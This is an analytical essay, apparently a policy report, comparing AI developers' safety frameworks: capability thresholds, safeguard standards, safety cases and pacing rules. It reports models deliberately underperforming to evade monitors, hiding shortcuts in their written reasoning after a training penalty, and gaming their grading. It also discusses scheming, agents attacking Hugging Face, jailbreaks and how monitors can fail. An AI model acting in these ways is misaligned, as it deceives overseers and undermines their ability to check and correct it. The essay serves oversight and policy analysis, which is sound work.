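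Amazon's and Microsoft's 2025 frameworks both covered weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon's also covered automated AI research, and Microsoft's covered advanced autonomy. Meta started from catastrophic scenarios and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. xAI relied more on the behaviour of the finished model, which was supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A very dangerous model could meet that limit if it refused reliably, so the limit measures a model's safeguards more than its capabilities.

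### How a developer decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of an attack and include questions about solving problems in the laboratory. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can involve expert attackers, outside evaluators, or laboratory studies that test whether the model's advice works in practice.

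The committee weighs the score alongside the soundness of the tests and any other evidence. This is sensible when a test is misleading, but it also lets a company under pressure explain away a bad result. A more serious weakness is that the committee may recommend no further action when a model scores below the indicative thresholds. If the cheap tests miss an ability, the more expensive tests that might detect it may never be run.

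Tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. METR lists measures to avoid this among the common elements of safety frameworks, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the tests are meant to find an upper bound. A developer could estimate one by adding a margin for how much better methods might raise the model's score. For example, if the threshold is 60%, the model scores 52%, and new prompting techniques usually add ten points, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

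OpenAI's framework has no general margin of this kind. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold margin, but Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. An immature science makes large errors more likely, so it is a poor reason to have no margin, even though it is a good reason to distrust any particular one.

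Models can also hide their abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. For models that do this, the Preparedness Framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the true result. Either would supply the missing margin, but only if OpenAI realises that the model is underperforming.

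In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring itself to make a positive case that a model is far enough from the capability thresholds. If it cannot make that case, it has to act as though the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

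When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but Claude Opus 4 had improved so much in these subjects that the company no longer could. It therefore released the model with the stronger filters and security that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

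OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for work on safeguards to start when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. OpenAI went further with its model Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. After a few days of preliminary tests, the company could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

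The final decision took another three and a half weeks, and the automated tests could not settle it. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The questions were therefore too easy to measure the limit of its ability, and OpenAI also feared that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI says it then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

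Any workable version of the "cannot rule out" rule implies a cutoff probability. In the earlier worked example, releasing a dangerous model without protections caused 20 units of expected harm and a month's delay caused one. If protections take a month to install and remove nearly all the risk, installing them is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 5%. If delay is five times as harmful, the cutoff rises to 25%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how small the chance must be before it considers a threshold ruled out, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

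The rule also makes a threshold less informative over time. In April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the current framework, were below High in every category. By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Once every new model meets the threshold, a developer needs a higher threshold or a direct estimate of risk to distinguish between releases.

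### The hard case of automated AI research

A threshold for automated AI research is especially hard to write. An exam can show whether a model understands how to grow a pathogen, but the concern with automated research is how fast a whole company makes progress, which also depends on its staff and its supply of chips. The harm is also indirect. OpenAI fears that new abilities would appear too quickly for its current oversight to handle, and Anthropic fears that all the other threats on its list would develop very quickly.

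Companies are also trying to cross this threshold, whereas no developer sets out to build a model that helps people poison others. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The new pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

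Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in one year.

The test is stricter than it sounds because automated researchers can probably improve methods much sooner than they can increase the supply of chips. If computing power still grows only threefold a year, better methods have to provide the remaining 27-fold improvement. That would take three years at the normal rate of threefold a year, so research on methods has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Researchers' productivity might have to rise even more, since Anthropic warns that doubling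 it would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has changed this test twice since its February 2026 rewrite. In April it changed how it would apply the threshold, including some substantive changes, to better match its original intention. In July, after the question came up in discussion, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

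Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly improvement to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, because a ninefold improvement would take two years at the slower rate. But the company has had ninefold years before, so it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the help from AI may continue to cancel out, keeping progress steady. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better successors at an ever faster rate. Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

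The July wording makes sense if speed is the only concern. However, half the progress at a company in this position would come from AI, and if the chip shortage ended, the company's pace could double without any further improvement in its models. Anthropic could still act in advance, because the test covers expected as well as observed acceleration, but it would have to predict the end of the shortage. An earlier threshold based on how much of the research AI already does would not need that prediction. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

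OpenAI's earlier level is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model had reached it. The Critical level can be met in either of two ways. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is producing a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), "sustainably for several months". On Anthropic's measure, making five years of progress at the normal rate in one year would be a 59,000-fold scale-up.

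In May 2026, the LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that this test would come far too late. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps to five times its normal speed, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress before it had to stop, including the half year's worth it would have made anyway. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months.

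These are years of progress at the 2024 pace. In calendar time, the test would be three to six months late, which is still long if each month brings five months' worth of new abilities. Assuming a sudden jump is also generous to OpenAI, as the post says. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, the company would make three years' progress in that year and another two and a half in the next six months.

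The argument is weaker in its reading of the rule. The post describes a fivefold pace "sustained" for several months, but OpenAI's word is "sustainably", which could mean that the company has to act as soon as it judges that it can keep up the pace, perhaps after a single four-week generation. OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. The leading indicator, which the post dismisses as too late to be useful, might be met before the fivefold pace, for instance if a chip shortage held back a superhuman researcher. OpenAI would be years late only if it read the rule narrowly and its forecasts failed, but the wording allows the narrow reading.

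Anthropic's twofold threshold is lower than OpenAI's fivefold one, but crossing it has weaker consequences. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, promises more security research, monitoring and outside review, and must delay development only in certain competitive situations.

A lower threshold is also harder to detect. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that methods in the first stage of training take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency, so the fastest plausible pace is about three times the slowest. A developer this unsure of its normal pace could easily miss a doubling, while a fivefold increase should stand out. The post suggests that even a fivefold change might be hard to detect, because many recent gains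 come from later stages of training, where researchers measure progress less precisely. Developers have better records of their own progress than outsiders do, but this offers little reassurance when the developer alone decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

The post proposes a simpler test, which is to halt development when a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR, reaches two months. A model with that time horizon can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person two months, roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but the time horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, so raising the threshold from one month to four would delay the halt by only about seven months. Building the test would be harder than choosing the number, because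 someone would have to design tasks that take two months, pay skilled people to complete them for comparison, and find a fair way to mark the results.

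## How much risk reduction counts as enough

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to decide how good the safeguards must be before going ahead. The standard can be a list of controls, such as filters on the model's answers and two-person approval for access to its weights. It can instead be a result the controls must achieve, such as surviving 300 hours of expert attack, as the filters had to in the imagined release. Or it can require a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is low enough, and leave the choice of controls open.

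Engineers call an argument of this kind a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the imagined biology model, a safety case might claim that public release will not noticeably raise the chance of an attack, because novices cannot get past the filters, monitors will catch anyone who does, and no one can steal the weights. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

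### What each standard makes easy to check

A list of required controls is the simplest standard to check. An auditor can quickly find out whether a company has filters and whether two people must approve access to the weights. But a developer can satisfy every item with weak controls, such as a filter that blocks only the word "anthrax". A list also becomes less effective over time, because attackers look for whatever it leaves out.

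If a policy requires a filter to achieve a certain test result, a useless filter will fail, and outsiders can repeat the test to confirm the result. But the developer still chooses the test, so it can hire weak attackers or prepare the filter for the attacks it expects.

Even when a test is conducted honestly, finding no way through a filter proves less than it seems to. If experts found ways through at a steady average rate of one every 100 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 300 hours, so a clean 300-hour test cannot confidently rule that rate out. If one in 10,000 of the model's million users attacked the filter for ten hours each, they would spend 1,000 hours in total, enough for about ten successful attacks at the same rate if they were as skilled as the experts.

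A safety metric can also improve while the danger stays the same. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A safeguard standard that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have been met despite this rise.

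A safety case can deal with problems like these, because its writer has to explain why 300 hours of testing is enough for a million users, or why the model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. It can also cover how several safeguards work together. But somebody must judge whether the argument is sound, and its writers usually want to release the model. Readers can also easily overlook a danger that the writer never thought of, whereas a missing control is visible on a checklist. Anthropic, which now favours arguments, concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

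Publishing safety cases helps because it lets more people notice what is missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to assess compliance with any future regulation. A good safety case would include lists and test results as evidence for its claims.

### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), a term that covered both classes of models and the controls each class required. In October 2024 the company narrowed the term to groups of safeguards. It also rewrote the requirements for the third level, ASL-3, to describe the overall standard that protections had to meet instead of individual measures. Anthropic wanted to be able to change its safeguards as it learned more about the risks.

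A standard of this type depends on which attackers it covers. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons knowledge came from many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the filters on almost any question) was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use.

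The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Whatever the motive, excluding some attackers from the standard made it easier to meet without improving security.

Some of Anthropic's requirements already called for arguments by then. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

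The February 2026 rewrite extended this approach to future models generally. Anthropic says it found lists of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that models do not yet have. It now prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. It still uses the ASL labels, but only for protections already in place.

The policy's note on this change gives no example of a list that went wrong. The closest example is from October 2024, when Anthropic stopped automatically requiring ASL-3 protections for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. It had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not justify such strong protections. This supports the complaint about rigidity, although the mistake was about when the list applied, and the items on it may have been fine. The complaint is more convincing for abilities that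 are still far off than for those models already have. Nobody in 2023 could know the right controls for a model that replaces a research department, but by 2026 developers had plenty of experience with filters for biology questions.

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table below summarizes both sets of measures for each of the policy's four thresholds.

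| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters at least as robust as its first ones, along with red-teaming, rewards for finding flaws, and security controls | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
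| New chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same holds even for well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| Sabotage by the model | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
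| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs, and test alignment systematically | No user gains significant help in causing a catastrophe, even with a leading state's backing, and nor does any insider, including the chief executive. The models are also unlikely to cause one by themselves |

The middle column consists mostly of things to do, and a developer could do all of them and still be unable to make the argument in the right-hand column. For new weapons, Anthropic thinks the argument would probably require security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. In its own plan for that threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and does not mention RAND's scale.

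Anthropic's confidence also varies by row. It expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risks, and says it cannot make guarantees alone about AI this advanced. Its firmest expectations are for some of the less demanding standards.

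Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss, where relevant, whether the company believes it meets the industry standard, which makes the gap easier to see. This is more informative than a single vague promise. But Anthropic's unconditional commitments are mainly to activities and disclosures, and the criteria for when the risk is low enough are in a column that the company does not promise to follow.

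### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI combines all three kinds of standard. For models at the High level, its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires specific security practices, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring of security logs and regular outside audits. For other safeguards, it sets out a procedure that ends in a written report and a judgement.

Suppose a new chatbot is at the High level for biology. OpenAI's staff begin by identifying the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm. For example, a novice might talk the model into giving instructions, or someone OpenAI has banned might open a new account. OpenAI considers harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model, which acts against its makers' intentions.

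Staff then choose safeguards for each pathway. To show that they have dealt with a malicious user, they can rely on one or more of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model.
- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people with access will not misuse the model in this way.

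To address the risk of a misaligned model, a developer can claim that the model cannot act by itself, has sound values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the permissions and connections it would need to do harm. Again, any one of these five claims can be enough for a given pathway.

Each safeguard also needs a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must reach. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort attackers need to break the filters, how long engineers take to fix a new jailbreak, and how often testers can create a certain number of accounts undetected. For safeguards against a misaligned model, one suggestion is to train an agent to be hostile and measure how reliably the monitors catch it.

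Staff put the results into a Safeguards Report, where they match the pathways to the safeguards, describe how well the safeguards work, assess the residual risk and note any important limitations. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need few new tests. That saves time, but a filter that was adequate for an older model may not be for a more capable one.

The Safety Advisory Group considers the report, the evidence on the model's abilities, the description of the threat, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends release. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as one limited to trusted customers. The group tries to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive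 as possible, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The framework has no corresponding standard for the Critical level, which Astra reached in September 2026, and left OpenAI to specify one later.

### Does the procedure say what is enough?

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never states what level of assurance would suffice. He points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability, so readers can't learn from the phrase what OpenAI will require for this one. OpenAI, however, had promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

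The procedure is stronger because staff now have to name the pathways, measure each safeguard and write down the residual risk. But the framework sets no passing threshold for any of the measures it suggests. It does not specify, for example, whether the filters should take attackers ten hours to break or 10,000.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to set a pass mark for every safeguard, and OpenAI could fairly argue that a single pass mark for biology, hacking and misaligned models would make little sense. However, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the pass marks or to fix them before the test results come in. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a safeguard met a demanding pass mark or one that staff chose after seeing the score.

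Setting a separate pass mark for each safeguard also doesn't set a limit on the total risk. Suppose the filters must block 99% of harmful requests and the monitors must catch 95%. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 2,000 gets past both. If every request that gets past the filters also gets past the monitors, one in 100 does, which is 20 times as many, and both safeguards still meet their pass marks. The Safeguards Report's assessment of residual risk should reflect this, but the framework sets no maximum for residual risk either.

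Stein-Perlman is most worried about misaligned models. OpenAI suggests that evidence of sound values could come from adversarial tests and from the record of earlier models. Stein-Perlman replies that watching a model's behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming (behaving well in order to pursue hidden goals later). Such a model could act so rarely that no test catches it. Even after 10,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of three in 10,000 is still just about plausible, and would mean 300 failures in a million uses. That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when it knows it is in a test.

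He is less critical of the safeguards against malicious users. He accepts that the three claims are valid routes to safety, and thinks small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurred, while the company could still withdraw the model. That is less reassuring for biology, where a single success could be catastrophic. He also doubts that a low number of past jailbreaks is much evidence of how a new model would withstand repeated attacks by a skilled team.

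The objection is correct about the published text, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's internal thresholds are lax. For security, Stein-Perlman wants companies to say which attackers they plan to withstand and to report, for example, that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. Similar disclosures would help with the other safeguards too.

OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties goes a little further. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, after allowing for safety margins. It gives no number for those levels, so "acceptable" is no more precise than "sufficiently". But the framework also requires a written justification that lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For the imagined biology model, one such condition might be the discovery of a universal jailbreak. Listing them is useful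 because it helps the company know when to reopen the decision.

### What the published numbers measure

A few developers publish numbers, but these measure how well safeguards perform, not how much risk remains. xAI's limit is that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. This rate is an average over a set of test questions, so whether a model passes depends on which questions are in the set. A model that answers ten out of 100 difficult requests fails, with a rate of 10%. If the testers add 150 easy requests and the model refuses them all, the rate falls to 4% and the same model passes.

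An average refusal rate also does not show how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse one question every time and always answer another. In that case, the developer needs to know which questions the model answers, which the average does not show.

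In August 2026, OpenAI published time limits for its monitoring of models in training and testing. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

These limits are precise, and anyone with access to the logs could check them. But they measure response time from detection, so they don't cover problems the monitors miss. They also allow up to an hour between detection and pause. Preparing a biological attack takes far longer than that, but a capable model could do a lot of damage to a computer network in an hour.

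Anthropic plans to keep its filters at least as robust as its first ones. This relative standard prevents the company from quietly weakening the filters, but the benchmark stays fixed while models become more capable and attackers more skilled.

Turning any of these figures into a level of risk requires knowing how many people will try to misuse the model, how capable they are, and how much harm each success would do. A safeguard that stops 99% of capable attackers would let through an average of one if 100 try and 100 if 10,000 try. A developer therefore cannot judge whether the risk is acceptable from the safeguard's figure alone, but that figure is far easier to verify than an estimate of the risk, and a safety case can use it as evidence.

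### Safety cases in practice

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

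The proposal tries to counter one-sided arguments by requiring a "dissent report". According to the Chinese journalist 卜淑情 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to identify weaknesses in the case and independently assess the risk, and the training team has to respond. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case. The dissent report is weaker than outside review because its writer works for the same company, but it does make someone responsible for finding dangers the case missed.

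Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 shows how a developer argues that a finished model is safe enough. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) first describes the safeguards: training, interventions while the model is in use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, "AI control" through monitoring and prevention, and an access programme for trusted users. It then assesses the dangers.

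The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first describes the threats. It then assesses Argon against Google's critical capability level and its lower tracked level, and covers further tests and the work of independent testers. Before concluding, it considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. This order is sensible because low scores are weak evidence if the model was hiding its ability.

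About half of that chapter's ten pages cover the critical capability level, and none of its headings is specifically about safeguards, which have their own chapter. This layout suits a case based on what a model cannot do, but a case based on safeguards needs to link each pathway to the measure that blocks it, as OpenAI's procedure does. Developers will rely more on such cases as their models cross more thresholds.

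Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Argon would therefore have failed a rule that allowed no attempt to deceive an overseer. A safety case can treat the two findings differently by arguing that gaming a grade does far less harm than disabling a monitor. That is reasonable as a judgement about harm, but both behaviours involve getting round the people or systems that check the model's work, so the attempts in training are a reason to place less weight on the clean test results.

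As a precaution, Google also does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it cites the training run with the hidden shortcuts as an example of why. This protects Google's future evidence by keeping the reasoning more useful to monitors, although a model may still leave out something that matters.

Google published this account on 13 October. According to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it made the model available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers the same day. Independent testers had contributed to the safety report, but other outsiders could look for flaws in the published argument only once the public had the model.

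## Pacing rules

A pacing rule limits how fast a developer may build or release models, even when no model has crossed a capability threshold. Whether the rule applies depends on how much time has passed, or how far the models have advanced, since the last test, report or release. For example, a rule that made developers wait 60 days before using a much stronger model in their research would delay even a model that had passed every safety test.

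The main reason to delay a model that looks safe is that tests only cover dangers somebody has thought of. Extra time gives staff and outsiders a chance to notice others. There are five main kinds of pacing rule.

| Kind | What the developer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Test again after a set time or a set amount of progress | Anthropic's interval of six months, from October 2024 |
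| Safety buffer | Act while its models are still some distance from a dangerous ability | Anthropic's original sixfold margin |
| Reporting deadline | Publish an assessment by a set date | Anthropic's Risk Reports, every three to six months |
| Staged access | Release a model to a small group before a larger one | Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026 |
| Waiting period | Keep a finished model out of some or all uses for a set time | Anthropic's 14 days before a new model helps with capabilities research |

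Only staged access and waiting periods delay a model by themselves. A testing interval delays it if the developer must finish the tests before continuing, and a reporting deadline might not cause any delay.

### Testing intervals and buffers

Anthropic's first policy tied its tests to "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic had to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests also had to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. A model that barely passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that ability.

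In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months to allow more thorough testing. It also removed the sixfold buffer because it did not know how large a buffer should be.

The longer interval between tests is easier to defend than the missing buffer. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, it triples in six months. Without a buffer, a model just below a threshold at one test could be well past it before the next. The positive case that Anthropic began to require can also guard against this, but it relies on a judgement that the model is "far enough" from a threshold rather than on a fixed factor of six.

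Unlike a calendar, the fourfold trigger also makes tests more frequent if progress speeds up enough, without anyone having to rewrite the policy. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes between seven and eight months to grow fourfold, so the six-month interval runs out first. If progress doubles in speed, fourfold growth takes less than four months and the compute trigger comes first.

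Anthropic's current policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Between two reports six months apart, effective compute could grow threefold at the normal pace, or ninefold at twice that pace, which is as much as it would normally grow in a year. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This requirement keeps up with faster progress, but the company decides which models qualify.

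### How long testing takes

Thorough testing is slow, so commercial pressure can shorten it even if the written rules stay the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes April 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI relies on automated tests partly to keep up with frequent updates to its models.

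Heidecke's reply is reasonable for questions that a computer can mark. If a machine can run 1,000 biology questions overnight, there is little point in spreading them over a month. But the reply does not cover cases like Astra, which OpenAI needed another three and a half weeks to classify after the preliminary tests. A short review may therefore be enough for a clearly harmless model but far too short for one near a threshold, and a developer does not know which it has until it has done some of the testing.

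More capable models may also need longer tests. In the LessWrong proposal *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, are hard to bring out in a short period. A model that behaves well for an hour may misbehave in the third week of a project, which an hour-long test cannot reveal. Automation allows testers to run many such projects at once but does not make each one much shorter.

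### Staged access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Staged access suits the danger of cyberattacks well because once defenders fix a flaw during the first stage, the model cannot help anyone exploit it later, at least on computers whose owners install the fix. In biology, by contrast, giving 500 vetted virologists a model for two months does little to reduce the harm an attacker could do with it in the third month, unless the virologists use the time to develop a vaccine or a better filter.

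A first stage can also reveal faults in the safeguards, but it will probably miss rare ones. Suppose users find a universal jailbreak once every 100,000 user-days on average. If 1,000 people use the model for two weeks, or 14,000 user-days, the chance that any of them finds one is about 13%. A million users would find about ten a day. The real chance in the first stage is probably lower than 13%, because the developer chose users who were unlikely to attack the model. Paid attackers therefore provide better evidence about jailbreaks than trusted customers do.

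The developer also has to decide when each stage ends. It can set a date, as in the imagined release with two weeks of limited access, or a condition. Anthropic set a condition in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A condition prevents the developer from releasing a model before the work is done, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a date, because the developer usually judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

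Another gap in staged access is that it restricts outsiders but not the developer's own staff. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Rules on public release would not stop a company from using such a model to build the next one.

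### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

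Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act by themselves well enough for researchers to learn much from them, so his question was "what would you do with the extra time?" He now thinks that current models provide rich evidence of what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei believes that k, the earlier example's measure of how fast safety work removes risk, has risen. If a month's work removes 39% of the remaining risk, 60 days' work removes about 63%. In the slow case, with k at a tenth of that value, 60 days' work removes only 9%. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how productive safety researchers would be during the wait. It also depends on whether they would be working on the right problems, which is harder to know.

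On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The last part would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter article on the essay.

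Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It can still use the model for safety and security work, so the people doing that work have a better tool than its capabilities researchers for those two weeks. But the two kinds of work overlap. For example, a tool that finds faults in training code can make training both safer and faster.

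Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company used the time to move more people into security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is still not satisfied in January.

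In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, 60 to 90 days would be a lot for one company to give up alone, which may be why Anthropic proposes that wait for everyone and has adopted 14 days for itself. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was different because it was a response to a particular model's abilities.

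### What a wait would change

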